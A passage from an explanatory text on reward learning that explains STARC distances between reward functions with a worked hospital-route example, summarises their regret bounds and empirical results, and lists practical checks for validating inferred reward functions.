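2. Divide by the size of the result, so that the scale of the rewards no longer matters.
3. Measure the distance between the two standardised functions.

One way to carry out the first step is to choose any fixed policy π, such as acting at random, and replace each reward with

E[r + γV^π(s′)] − V^π(s)

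This is the advantage of the action relative to π. In the hospital example, the routes through the wards, basement and garden have rewards of 10, 8 and 2 under A, with an average of 6.67. If π chooses among them at random, their advantages are 3.33, 1.33 and −4.67. Dividing these by their Euclidean length, 5.89, gives 0.57, 0.23 and −0.79. After the same calculation for the other candidates, the distance between A and B rounds to 2.00, close to the maximum of 2, and the distance between A and C is 1.23.

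The second distance reflects how A and C rank all policies, so it can be large even though the wards are best under both. An agent that switches from the basement to the garden raises its return under C from 8 to 9 but lowers its return under A from 8 to 2. The ranking of suboptimal policies matters in practice because training often stops before it reaches the optimum.

Skalse and colleagues prove that the distance gives both an upper and a lower bound on the worst case of this kind of loss. Suppose training on the inferred rewards moves an agent from one policy to another that is at least as good under those rewards. The true loss, as a share of the gap between the best and worst possible returns, is at most a constant times the distance. For at least one such change, it is also at least another constant times the distance. A small distance is therefore both sufficient and necessary for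 a low worst-case loss. The constants depend on the environment, so a distance of 0.1 does not mean a loss of 10 per cent.

Across 49,152 pairs of reward functions in random environments with 32 states, the correlation with regret was 0.86 for a STARC distance and 0.78 for each of two earlier measures, EPIC and DARD. In a simulated robot-arm task with continuous states, the STARC distance ranked four altered reward functions in the expected order. However, its estimate for two equivalent reward functions was about 0.9 instead of 0, probably because of sampling noise. In large tasks, the distances may therefore be more useful for ranking reward functions than for deciding whether one is good enough.

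*Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) objects that such a distance is meant to avoid training a policy, yet computing V^π can take a similar amount of work. A more basic limit is that judging an inferred reward function this way requires the true one. Without it, an observer can still measure the distance between reward functions inferred from two groups of labelers, or from differently worded questions, to see whether they represent the same goal.

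### Checking an inferred reward function

The first test of an inferred reward is whether it predicts held-out choices. Answers from one person, or about one pair, tend to resemble each other, so it is better to hold out whole people or whole pairs than single answers. Zilberstein and colleagues asked each of their 26 participants ten extra questions, and the inferred weights predicted 76 per cent of the answers, or 80 per cent when answers of "too close to call" were excluded. Labelers can also test the trained agent's decisions by comparing its recorded behaviour with a reasonable alternative. In the corridor, a single comparison between the two exits would expose the error that random pairs almost always miss.

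Next, rehearse the whole procedure with a known reward function. Simulate as many answers as the real labelers will give, infer the rewards, train a policy and calculate its regret. The simulated labelers should sometimes break the assumed preference model, as people do. Three precautions make the rehearsal more informative:

- Train a new agent from scratch on the finished reward function. McKinney, Duan and colleagues (2022), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, found that learned rewards can fail when reused in this way, a problem that the performance of the original agent does not reveal.
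- Track the true return throughout training. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* shows that optimising an imperfect reward often improves true performance up to a point and then lowers it, and proposes a rule for stopping early.
- Report the worst runs as well as the average, because a few disastrous policies can disappear in a mean.

With real labelers, the true reward is unknown, so a policy's regret cannot be calculated, and its score under the inferred reward is not a substitute. Zilberstein and colleagues' heart-allocation policy achieved 95 per cent of the value that perfect foresight would allow, compared with 66 per cent for the current US policy. But they calculated both figures with the inferred weights, so the comparison tests how well the policy was optimised, not whether the weights are right. A partial substitute is to calculate the policy's regret under several reward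 functions that fit the labelers' answers about equally well. If the regret is high under any of them, the observer should ask more questions.

A final test is to change the environment, for example by blocking a common route, opening a new one or altering the odds of a gamble, then train a new agent on the same inferred rewards and measure its regret. In the nine-cell grid, using the optimal advantages as rewards does no harm until the chute opens. A STARC distance calculated with the new transitions can give an early warning. Running the old policy in the changed environment is also useful. If the new agent does no better, the inferred reward function has no advantage over copying the old behaviour in that environment. Wilde and colleagues found that low regret in one driving scenario predicted low regret in others (a correlation of 0.92) far better than accurate weights did (0.28). In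 their navigation task, where each feature described one area of the map, neither measure predicted how the robot would do on a new route.
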